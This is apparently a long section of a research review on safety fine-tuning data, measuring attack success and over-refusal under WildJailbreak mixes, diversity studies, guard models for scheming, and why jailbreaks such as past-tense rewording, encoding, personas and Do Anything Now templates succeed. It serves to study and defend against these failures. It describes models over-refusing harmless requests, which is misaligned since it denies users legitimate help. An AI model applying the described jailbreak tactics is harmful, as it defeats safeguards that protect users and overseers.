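GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts. It based some of the harmless ones on XSTest's ten types and others on sensitive subjects that people can ask about innocently. The researchers also collected jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations and sorted them into about 5,700 clusters. Language models then disguised the direct prompts by rewriting each one with two to seven of these tactics. They did this to both harmful and harmless prompts, so across the whole set a disguise does not indicate harm. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, and each disguised harmful prompt has the same refusal as its direct version.

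The researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instruction examples. They had removed all refusals from these examples because some replies first refused and then complied. The full mix added 50,000 WildJailbreak examples of each type. Other mixes left out one or more types.

| Safety examples added | ASR, direct | ASR, disguised | Over-refusal, direct (XSTest) | Over-refusal, disguised |
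|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only, direct and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Direct only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Disguised only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

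The test set had 2,000 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, all disguised. When the researchers left all harmless safety examples out of training, the attack success rate (ASR) on the harmful requests fell from 1.7% to 0.2%, or about 30 fewer harmful replies. But the model refused 54.4% of the harmless requests, up from 1.6% (136 refusals instead of 4).

Over-refusal of direct harmless prompts was 8.8% with all four types of examples and 10.0% with harmful examples only, a difference of just three prompts out of 250. On XSTest alone, the harmful-only model would therefore have looked well balanced.

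The likely reason is that the model had learned to treat the disguise itself as the sign of harm. Its training set still contained 300,000 ordinary requests with answers, so refusing everything would not have fitted the data. But nearly every prompt that looked like a jailbreak came with a refusal, and the look of the prompt was enough to predict the right reply. Such a model would refuse to write the story about the nosy man and the dog. The other rows fit this explanation. Over-refusal of disguised prompts is above 50% in the two mixes that contain disguised harmful requests without disguised harmless ones, and below 3% in all the others. (The model did not rely on the disguise entirely, since it still answered nearly half of the disguised harmless prompts.)

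Leaving out the disguised examples caused the opposite error. The model trained on direct requests gave harmful replies to 1.9% of direct harmful requests but to 57.5% of disguised ones, not far below the 71.0% for the model with no safety examples. Training on disguised requests transferred somewhat better to direct requests, where it reduced the rate of harmful replies from 59.1% to 20.8%.

These tests were close to the training data. The 2,000 disguised test requests ask for new harmful things, but the researchers disguised them with tactics from the same collection, so the 1.7% is the rate for a familiar kind of attack. XSTest was also partly familiar to the models, because GPT-4 had followed its ten types when writing the direct harmless examples. Even so, the full mix did not bring XSTest refusals below the 8.4% of the model with no safety examples. Some of the remaining refusals may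 come from the scoring. Röttger and colleagues count a reply that rejects a nonsensical question as compliance, but the GPT-4 judge used in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* may sometimes count it as a refusal.

### The number of examples

The mixes may also have differed in size. The full mix had 200,000 safety examples, and if the researchers left types out without replacing them, the harmful-only mix had 100,000. A difference between two rows could then come partly from the amount of data.

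A second series of runs removes this doubt for some of the mixes. The researchers halved the general set to 150,000 examples and added equal numbers of safety examples, from 2,000 to 60,000, covering all four types, only the direct types or only the disguised types. At 60,000 examples, ASR on disguised requests was 2.3% for all four types, 2.8% for disguised only and 57.0% for direct only. More direct examples therefore don't make up for missing disguised ones. On direct harmful requests, ASR was lowest for direct only, at 0.6%, compared with 2.5% for all four types and 15.7% for disguised only.

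The series has no harmful-only mix, but its results make it unlikely that dataset size explains the 54.4%. With only 2,000 safety examples of all four types, about 500 of them disguised and harmless, over-refusal of disguised prompts was 8.8%, far lower than for the model trained on a hundred thousand harmful examples.

| Safety examples, all four types | ASR, disguised | Over-refusal, disguised | ASR, jailbreaks from another source |
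|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 0.4% | 74.7% |
| 2,000 | 9.5% | 8.8% | 33.7% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| 20,000 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| 40,000 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 12.3% |
| 60,000 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 14.3% |

The first 2,000 examples produced most of the improvement in refusing harmful requests. They also raised over-refusal the most, but further examples reduced it. A model seems to need fewer examples to learn to refuse than to learn when not to.

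*WILDTEAMING at Scale* combines the two errors into a rate of satisfactory replies. This is the average of the share of harmful requests on which the attack fails and the share of harmless requests that the model answers. It reports that the runs needed up to 60,000 safety examples to pass 95%. For disguised prompts alone, 10,000 examples gave 95.2%. The larger sets mattered more for unfamiliar jailbreaks, where the attack success rate kept dropping until about 40,000 examples.

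General ability did not drop much with any amount of safety data. The score on a broad multiple-choice exam was 49.5% without safety examples and 49.7% with all 200,000. The share of general replies that GPT-4 rated above those of an older OpenAI model fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

### Jailbreaks from another source

The last column of that table comes from a test with 300 prompts, which combine harmful requests with human-written jailbreak templates from the public collection Do Anything Now. After training on the full mix, with all 300,000 general examples, ASR on this test was 14.0%.

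The researchers compare this with an ASR of 49.7% for a model trained on the original general set, which contained refusals. A model trained on the same general examples without refusals is a closer control, and its ASR was 66.0%. Adding examples from the Do Anything Now collection to those general examples reduced ASR only to 27.3%, so WildJailbreak protected the model better against these templates than examples from their own source did.

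Leaving out the harmless examples made the model worse on this test. ASR was 36.7% with harmful examples only and 14.0% with all four types. With disguised examples only, it was 44.3% without the harmless ones and 16.0% with them. This reverses the usual trade-off, in which harmless examples slightly reduce safety. One possible explanation is that WildJailbreak disguises both harmful and harmless requests, so a model trained on both can't use the disguise to tell them apart and has to use the underlying request, which it can still detect inside an unfamiliar template. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* does not test this explanation, and the training mixes may have differed in size.

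These attacks were also not fully new. The researchers took their tactics from real users' conversations, and users often copy popular templates, so the training set probably contained some of the same tactics.

### Preferred replies from older preference sets

Before WildJailbreak, most open safety data came as preference pairs. Developers can turn these into SFT examples by keeping only the preferred reply from each pair. The researchers did this with two well-known sets, HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, and added the resulting examples to the same general examples.

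| Safety data added | ASR, direct | ASR, disguised | Over-refusal, direct (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% |
| HH-RLHF, preferred replies | 45.3% | 69.2% | 14.0% |
| Safe-RLHF, preferred replies | 77.4% | 69.0% | 6.4% |
| Both | 69.2% | 69.7% | 7.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% |

Training on the preferred replies from Safe-RLHF made the model more harmful on direct requests than it was with no safety data. Those from HH-RLHF helped a little but raised over-refusal. Neither set made much difference on disguised requests.

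The researchers suggest that a preferred reply is only known to be better than the reply it was paired with. If a labeller chose between two harmful replies, the milder one is still harmful, and SFT teaches the model to give it. A preference loss could at least have used the comparison. Coverage may also matter, because the older datasets contain few disguised prompts.

### Later experiments on the mix

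WildJailbreak's experiments used a 2023 model with no earlier safety training. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, used WildJailbreak's prompts on two somewhat newer models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They kept the harmful examples fixed, which makes the effect of the harmless ones easier to isolate.

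The researchers gave each model 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 replies to each. Three automatic judges voted on whether each reply was harmful. The researchers kept the prompts that drew both harmful and safe replies, about 2,400 per model, and used one of the model's own safe replies to each as the SFT target. They trained one version of each model on the hardest half of these prompts, the ones that had most often drawn harmful replies, and another on a random half. Two more versions trained on the same harmful prompts in the same order, alternating with an equal number of disguised harmless prompts paired with the model's own helpful replies. None of these sets included general instruction examples.

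Each cell in the table gives the figure for the 8B model first, then the 3B model. The first two measures use WildJailbreak's test prompts, and the third uses plain harmless prompts from another dataset.

| Training set | ASR, disguised | Over-refusal, disguised | Over-refusal, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% / 20.1% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Hardest harmful | 2.1% / 1.1% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
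| Random harmful | 3.1% / 0.9% | 78.6% / 91.4% | 35.7% / 43.5% |
| Hardest harmful + harmless, 1:1 | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |
| Random harmful + harmless, 1:1 | 7.9% / 6.8% | 30.0% / 52.4% | 16.7% / 13.7% |

Models trained only on harmful examples again refused most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal on this test by 24 to 49 percentage points but raised ASR by 2 to 6 points. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained each model on plain harmless prompts, using the same number as there were harmful prompts in the unmixed sets. Over-refusal of disguised prompts then rose by 10 points for the larger model and 3 for the smaller, so the harmful examples caused most of the rise seen after training on the unmixed sets.

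Unlike in WildJailbreak's experiments, training on harmful examples alone also increased refusals of plain harmless prompts. The larger model refused about a third of them. The 300,000 answered requests in the earlier training mix probably explain much of this difference, because they taught the model to answer ordinary prompts. Disguised harmless examples partly had the same effect here, since they more than halved over-refusal of plain prompts even though the set contained no plain ones.

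A 1:1 ratio also gave much worse results here than in WildJailbreak's experiments, where about 500 disguised harmless examples kept over-refusal of disguised prompts at 8.8%. With roughly 1,200 such examples, over-refusal in this experiment was still between 30% and 66%. The number of harmless examples can't explain this, so the starting model and the missing general examples are more likely causes. Llama 3 8B refused 22.4% of the disguised harmless prompts before the experiment, and a ratio that suits an untrained model may make one that already refuses readily too cautious.

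The choice of harmful examples also affected the balance between resisting attacks and over-refusing. In mixed sets with the same ratio of harmful to harmless examples, training on the hardest half of the harmful examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) about 3 points lower than training on a random half, but over-refusal of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts was 14 to 19 points higher. The results cover one family of models, and even the best mix left both models refusing more harmless prompts than they did originally.

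### Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked at what the harmless examples contain. A harmful request is made up largely of harmless parts. In a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, the cabinet, the office and the phrase "explain the steps" are all harmless, but training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal. The researchers call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

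They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else, so that the burglary became a question about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B from which someone had earlier removed the refusals. The loss was a weighted sum:

loss = α · (loss on harmful examples) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless examples)

Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up prompts. After training with α = 1, which uses only harmful examples, it refused all of them. With α = 0.2, which gives the harmless examples four times the weight of the harmful ones, it still refused 71.4%. When GPT-4o reworded the prompts so that they resembled the originals less, the refusal rate fell to 45.4%. Giving harmless examples more weight reduced refusals, but even with a large weight on them, the model could still refuse prompts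 that were close to the harmful ones.

The researchers then compared two harmless sets: Alpaca, with about 22,000 general instructions, and 248 matched examples made from the cleaned-up prompts. The model refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems with Alpaca and 1.0% with the matched examples. On a hard set of harmless look-alikes, the matched examples reduced refusals from 99.9% to 59.2%. ASR on three sets of harmful requests was higher with the matched examples, at 2.1% to 8.0%, compared with 0% to 1.4% with Alpaca. A version of Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the same pattern.

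Matched examples therefore helped much more than general ones, but they made the model somewhat less safe. The model also still refused more of the look-alikes than the original model, which had refused only 16.8% of them. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they counted every other reply to a harmful request as a successful attack, even if it was vague or useless.

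The Alpaca result is hard to reconcile with WildJailbreak's, where 300,000 general examples seem to have kept the model from refusing ordinary prompts. The experiments differ in the starting model, the amount of data and the weighting, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Including general examples evidently does not always prevent over-refusal, even of arithmetic.

### Ratios in current training

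Developers also face this choice when they adapt a finished model to a specific task, since that training can weaken its refusals. *DataRx* (2026) mixed different shares of safety data into the maths problems used to train Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. A lower attack success rate (ASR) generally came with more refusals on XSTest. With the Aegis safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced ASR, but in some cases adding more raised it again. The suggested reason is that the chosen examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the model fitted them closely and did not learn the wider boundary between harmful and harmless requests. If so, the best share depends on how varied the safety examples are, and a developer cannot carry it over from one dataset to another.

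The trade-off can also change during a single training run. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B during training on harmful prompts paired with refusals. At first, the model answered nearly everything. As it learned to refuse harmful prompts, it also stopped answering many of XSTest's harmless look-alikes. When training included a contrastive step, which teaches the model to separate look-alikes from harmful prompts, the model kept answering the look-alikes while its refusals of harmful prompts improved.

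Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts is still common. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a 1:1 split for reinforcement learning. Most of its harmless prompts are general instructions, but 10% of them, or about 5% of all prompts, come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful and that models tend to refuse. Given what Gupta and Xue found, the mix of harmless prompts probably matters at least as much as their number.

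### Desirable and undesirable replies in KTO

These experiments all vary the prompts. Methods that learn from bad replies raise a separate question of balance, between desirable and undesirable replies.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* with KTO, the loss for separately labelled replies. They removed increasing numbers of either desirable or undesirable examples from a general preference set of about 13,500. Each time, they adjusted KTO's two weights so that both classes kept the same total influence on the loss. An OpenAI model then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's.

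The model trained on the whole set won 65.9% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Removing examples of either class lowered this figure, but removing desirable examples lowered it much more than removing undesirable ones. The weights compensated for the smaller number of examples, so the drop must have come from losing the content of the removed examples. Giving the remaining good replies more weight did not replace the lost variety.

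One likely reason is that making an undesirable reply less probable does not determine what the model will say instead. Ethayarajh and colleagues had also found that desirable examples contributed more.

It is uncertain how far this applies to safety training. The judge compared general quality and did not measure ASR or over-refusal, and Ethayarajh and colleagues already make an exception for preventing toxic output in their advice on weights. LLaDA-8B is also unusual because it is a diffusion language model. It starts from a fully masked reply and fills in the words over several steps, so Jindal and colleagues had to replace the exact log-probabilities in KTO with estimates.

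## Controlled experiments on the size and diversity of the example set

Training sets with the same balance of harmful and harmless prompts can still differ in size and diversity. The effects of these two properties are hard to separate because larger sets usually contain more kinds of examples. Isolating the effect of diversity therefore requires keeping the number of examples fixed, which many experiments don't do.

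### Kinds of diversity and their measures

Examples can differ from each other in at least five ways.

| Kind of diversity | Two examples that differ in it | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of harm | Reading a neighbour's letters; forging a prescription | Spread over a list of harm categories |
| Wording and format | "How can I read his letters?"; "Write a guide to reading his letters." | Variety of vocabulary, overlap between prompts |
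| Disguise | A plain request; the same request inside a story | Share of prompts that use each jailbreak tactic |
| Length of conversation | A request in the first message; the same request in the tenth | Number of messages or tokens |
| Style of reply | A one-line refusal; a refusal with reasons and an alternative | Share of each type of reply |

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, measured the first three kinds in several safety datasets. For topics, a language model sorted the prompts into 100 categories of harmful intent, and the researchers computed the entropy

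H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of prompts in category i. Entropy is 0 if all the prompts are in one category and 6.64 if they are spread evenly over all 100. WildJailbreak scored 5.49, equivalent to an even spread over about 45 categories. The researchers' own dataset, TRIDENT-Core, scored 6.21, equivalent to about 74.

The type–token ratio measures variety in wording by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each prompt shares with the others, so a low score means more variety.

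Another way to measure diversity is to group the prompts' sentence embeddings into clusters and count the clusters, which doesn't require a list of categories in advance. Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But two prompts can be far apart because they differ in topic, wording or disguise, and the distance alone doesn't show which.

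### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs: the number of examples and their format

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, ran an early experiment on set size. They took 2,000 questions people had written to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe reply, usually a refusal. The researchers then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained three open models on the mix.

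Without safety examples, Llama 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. A separate model rated the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 4. The average rating began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Scores on general tests barely changed. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest.

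In WildJailbreak's experiments, over-refusal of disguised prompts fell as the set grew beyond 2,000 examples. Half of those examples were harmless requests with answers, whereas most of the safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues added were refusals. So the point at which more safety data becomes harmful probably depends on what the data contains.

The researchers also compared formats. Models trained on the original questions complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the instruction versions or on an even mix of the two. They did not establish why. One possible reason is that the 20,000 general examples mostly taught the model to carry out instructions, and training it to refuse only questions did little to change that.

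The tests also included a third format, opinion questions, which the training examples did not. When asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, even the model trained without safety examples replied safely, but it would still write an argument for the same claim when instructed to. All of these tests used direct requests, so they don't show how the models respond to jailbreaks.

### Behaviour-aware sampling: choosing from the same examples

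Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* are worth choosing. They sorted the examples by whether the prompt was harmful and whether the reply refused, then trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 safety examples, using one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness the most.

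The next experiment compared ways of choosing the same number of examples. The table shows average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. With no safety examples, the average was 2.37.

| Safety examples | Random choice | Even spread over harm categories | Even spread, refusals of harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
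| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The number of examples mattered far more than how evenly they covered topics. Going from 50 to 500 random examples lowered the score by 1.52. At any given size, an even spread over topics lowered it by at most 0.16 compared with random selection, and the margins of error overlapped. This may be because a random sample from a varied collection is already fairly varied. Keeping only refusals helped more than an even spread, especially at 100 and 150 examples, even though it made the replies less diverse.

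Pham and colleagues report up to 41% less harmful output. This matches their result for 100 refusals that a program had picked by comparing embeddings with examples of known harm categories, which brought the score down from 2.37 to 1.39. But 100 random examples already lowered it by 22%. With 150 examples picked by the same program the score was 1.44, about the same as for 150 random ones, so the 41% may owe something to luck. (The abstract describes the added data as 0.05% of the training set, but 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000.)

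The harmfulness ratings came from a scoring model built by Bianchi and colleagues, who found that it could mistake helpful answers for harmful ones, so it might favour refusals. On another test with a different judge, the order was the same at 150 examples, with an ASR of 27.4% for random examples, 23.4% for an even spread and 20.4% for an even spread of refusals. Over-refusal rose as the example sets grew.

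### STAR-1: a thousand examples for reasoning models

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They selected the examples for diversity, explicit reasoning about policy, and quality.

The initial collection contained 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. More than 90% were duplicates or near-duplicates, and removing them left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, received each remaining request with the relevant safety policy and wrote out its reasoning and a reply. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.

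To get down to 1,000, a program repeatedly removed the example with the highest value of

p_s · p_c

where p_s is the share of the remaining examples from the same source and p_c is the share in the same harm category. The program considered only examples whose source and category were both at least as common as average, which protected rare kinds of example.

Wang and colleagues trained five smaller models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's output. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average share of safe replies across four tests.

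| Safety training | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| None | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 method, 1,000 examples with lower quality scores | 83.9% |
| STAR-1 | 93.3% |
| STAR-1 with the reasoning removed | 79.2% |

SafeChain is an earlier safety dataset that also includes reasoning. Using forty times as many of its examples added only 3.5 percentage points, while choosing examples with higher quality scores in STAR-1 added 9.4. The written-out reasoning also helped some kinds of model, but an ordinary chat model of the same size gave 97.5% safe replies after training without it and 93.8% after training with it.

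None of these comparisons varies only the spread of topics or sources. Diversity was one of the principles behind STAR-1, but the experiments do not show that it contributed to the result.

The small set also caused over-refusal. Two models trained on STAR-1 refused an average of 31% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Adding up to 915 harmless variants of the harmful requests reduced the average to 22%, while the share of safe replies fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

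*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), which trains models to draft an answer and check it before replying, also found that a small set could be enough. After training on 500 of the 80,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B strongly resisted the few jailbreak methods tested. In a separate comparison, the full set protected better against unfamiliar jailbreaks than 63,000 examples based on WildJailbreak alone. The full set contained more types of jailbreak but was also larger, so this comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from that of size.

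### TRIDENT: changing one kind of diversity at a time

Wu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of each kind of diversity by training Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of their data. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

To test the effect of varied wording, the researchers made two less varied versions of TRIDENT-Core. They had a language model rewrite the prompts in simpler vocabulary for one, and selected prompts with a lot of overlap for the other. They then trained models on 3,000 examples from each version and from the original. The attack success rate, averaged over seven tests, was 27% with no safety training, 19% with each of the less varied sets and 12% with the original. The rewritten set better isolates the effect of wording, because selecting overlapping prompts probably also narrows their topics.

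To test topic diversity, Wu and colleagues compared training on two of their 14 broad harm categories with training on all 14. The narrow set gave slightly better protection in its own two categories and worse protection in most of the others. They describe controls for prompt length and disguise in this test, but not for the number of examples.

The disguise test used the same underlying requests, rewritten with either one of two methods or a mixture of six. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the four tests that used disguised requests.

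| Disguises in training | Past-tense rewording | Persona | Do Anything Now templates | JailbreakV, another jailbreak collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 41% | 44% | 49% | 45% |
| Past-tense rewording only | 12% | 49% | 30% | 28% |
| Paraphrasing and restructuring only | 20% | 36% | 26% | 24% |
| Mixture of six | 3% | 9% | 20% | 19% |

The mixture gave the best protection on every test, but its six methods included past-tense rewording and personas. Its training data therefore contained the persona disguise, unlike the data for the models trained on a single method. On the two outside jailbreak collections, the mixture beat the single methods by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

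The mixture's examples may have been harder as well as more varied, because the mixture included a disguised prompt only if it had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. The tests contained only harmful requests, so they could not measure whether more diversity increased over-refusal.

### Experiments in which volume mattered more

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, got a different result with DPO. They collected 2,949 harmful requests and applied a range of jailbreak styles to each. Every preference pair contained an unsafe reply from the model to be trained and a safe reply from another model. They trained two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on pairs covering one to six topics and one to twelve attack styles, then tested the models on other topics and styles.

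More variety lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of pairs had a stronger effect. Most of the improvement came with the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. Training on all available pairs lowered ASR by 10 to 30 percentage points.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict TRIDENT's. TRIDENT's mixture of disguises helped most when the test used a disguise from the mixture, whereas Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested only on styles absent from training. Their models had also already been through safety training, which probably covered many topics and disguises. They describe the subsets as controlled but don't say whether each comparison used equal numbers of pairs, so the experiment is weaker evidence on diversity than it first appears.

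Larger sets again made some models refuse more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused more than 20% of these prompts after training on about 4,000 pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version refused up to 70% of the hardest ones after 50,000 pairs, but the larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000.

Bad examples can also be made more diverse. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of sampling harmful replies to use as undesirable examples, with refusals as the desirable ones. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 24% with the method designed to produce the most varied replies, and to 36% and 41% with the other two. A method that explores more widely may also find more harmful replies, so its advantage could partly come from having more examples.

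Some evidence suggests that the content of a safety set mainly affects particular groups of attacks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable different models were to each prompt. Changing the safety data used in SFT altered this pattern of vulnerability more than repeating the training run with the same data did. Nearly all of the extra change was on WildJailbreak's prompts. On human-written jailbreaks, models trained on different safety data resembled each other at least as much as repeated runs did. The experiment covered three base models and only one alternative safety set.

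### Guard models and unfamiliar failures

A guard model reads a conversation and classifies it as safe or unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guards on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, scheming and lying about a failed software tool. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. A guard based on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, caught 90.8% of familiar failures but an average of 31.3% across the seven excluded kinds.

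The researchers then tested whether more diverse training data would help. For each kind of failure, they trained one guard on the original data plus the other six kinds. They compared it with six guards, each trained on the original data plus one of those kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. Both arrangements benefit when one kind of failure resembles another, so if the combined guard does better, it has probably learned something from the variety itself.

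The combined guard was much better at recognising scheming and hidden tool use, but the two arrangements performed about equally on most other kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with some unfamiliar failures but can't be relied on.

The comparison has two opposing biases. The combined guard has an advantage because it trained on more data than any of the separate guards. The six separate guards have an easier task because each could flag 1% of safe conversations, for a combined false alarm rate of up to 6%.

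These results apply only partly to models that write text. A guard only has to recognise that a finished conversation is unsafe, whereas a chatbot has to respond to a request as it comes in, and its training changes both how it recognises harm and what it writes. The guard experiment is therefore evidence about recognising unfamiliar harm, but not about whether a chatbot would then refuse, give a safe answer or comply anyway.

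### Which kinds of diversity have had a fair test

Among these experiments, the clearest tests with equal numbers of examples are TRIDENT's test of wording and the work by Pham and colleagues on topic and reply type. TRIDENT's disguise test also used matched requests, but the examples may have differed in difficulty. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* compared questions with instructions, using the same underlying requests in both formats.

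No experiment covered here has tested conversation length in this way. The reply experiments compared one type of reply with another, such as refusals with other safe replies, but did not compare a set of near-identical refusals with an equally large set of varied ones. They also did not vary the diversity of the harmless examples while keeping their number fixed. This omission is important for over-refusal because the experiments on balance suggest that a few well-matched harmless examples can reduce it more than thousands of general ones.

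## Tests against attacks that were absent from training

However varied a training set is, an attacker can look for a kind of prompt that it leaves out. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of why such prompts work, and researchers still use both.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. Wei and colleagues call this "competing objectives". An attacker can exploit it by adding a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the reply that the model can't follow while refusing. If the model follows the instruction, its reply starts like a helpful answer, and text that starts that way rarely turns into a refusal in the pretraining data. To check that the content of the instruction mattered, Wei and colleagues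 swapped it for a neutral one or reversed it, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful replies.

The other explanation, "mismatched generalisation", is that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than pretraining. A large model learns to read many unusual kinds of text, including encoded text, from the web. Safety examples are mostly ordinary questions, so the model may understand an encoded harmful request and answer it because it never learned to refuse requests in that form.

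To test these ideas, the researchers used each one to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the strongest chatbots of early 2023. They took 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the developers had already been able to train against them. GPT-4 wrote another 317, and the researchers kept only prompts that both models refused without an attack. The new attacks succeeded on all 32 prompts from the developers' testing and on more than 96% of the prompts overall. Any reply on the requested topic counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate, so these figures probably overstate how much usable help the models gave.

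Wei and colleagues argue that bigger models will not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do, which scale doesn't change. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a larger model learns more skills that the safety examples may not cover. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The success of the attacks supports the two explanations but doesn't prove them, since an attack can work for a reason other than the one that inspired it. Developers also can't use mismatched generalisation to predict where the gaps will be. Refusals do extend to some degree beyond the training examples, as those learned from WildJailbreak did to jailbreak templates from another source. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that combined attacks are one likely gap, since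 a model may resist two attacks separately but fail when they are combined, because the combination is further from anything in its training.

### Requests in the past tense

An encoded request looks nothing like an ordinary question, so it is not very surprising that models fail to refuse it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that refusals also failed on requests much closer to the training examples, in which they rephrased requests for instructions as questions about history. In the letters example, "How can I read my neighbour's letters without him noticing?" would become "How did people secretly read their neighbours' letters?"

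The tests used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, ten in each of ten categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each request up to 20 times. The table gives attack success rates (ASR), as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
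| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The exact rates depend on the judge. The past-tense rate for GPT-4o was 65% with a Llama 3 70B judge and 73% with a simple set of rules. The rate rose sharply for nearly every model under all three judges, so the effect itself is not in doubt.

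GPT-4o was slightly more vulnerable to this attack than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it resisted a known attack, GCG, far better. GCG automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a request. Ready-made GCG strings succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of the time on GPT-4o, according to the Llama judge. OpenAI had evidently made the newer model more resistant to GCG without making it more resistant to this attack.

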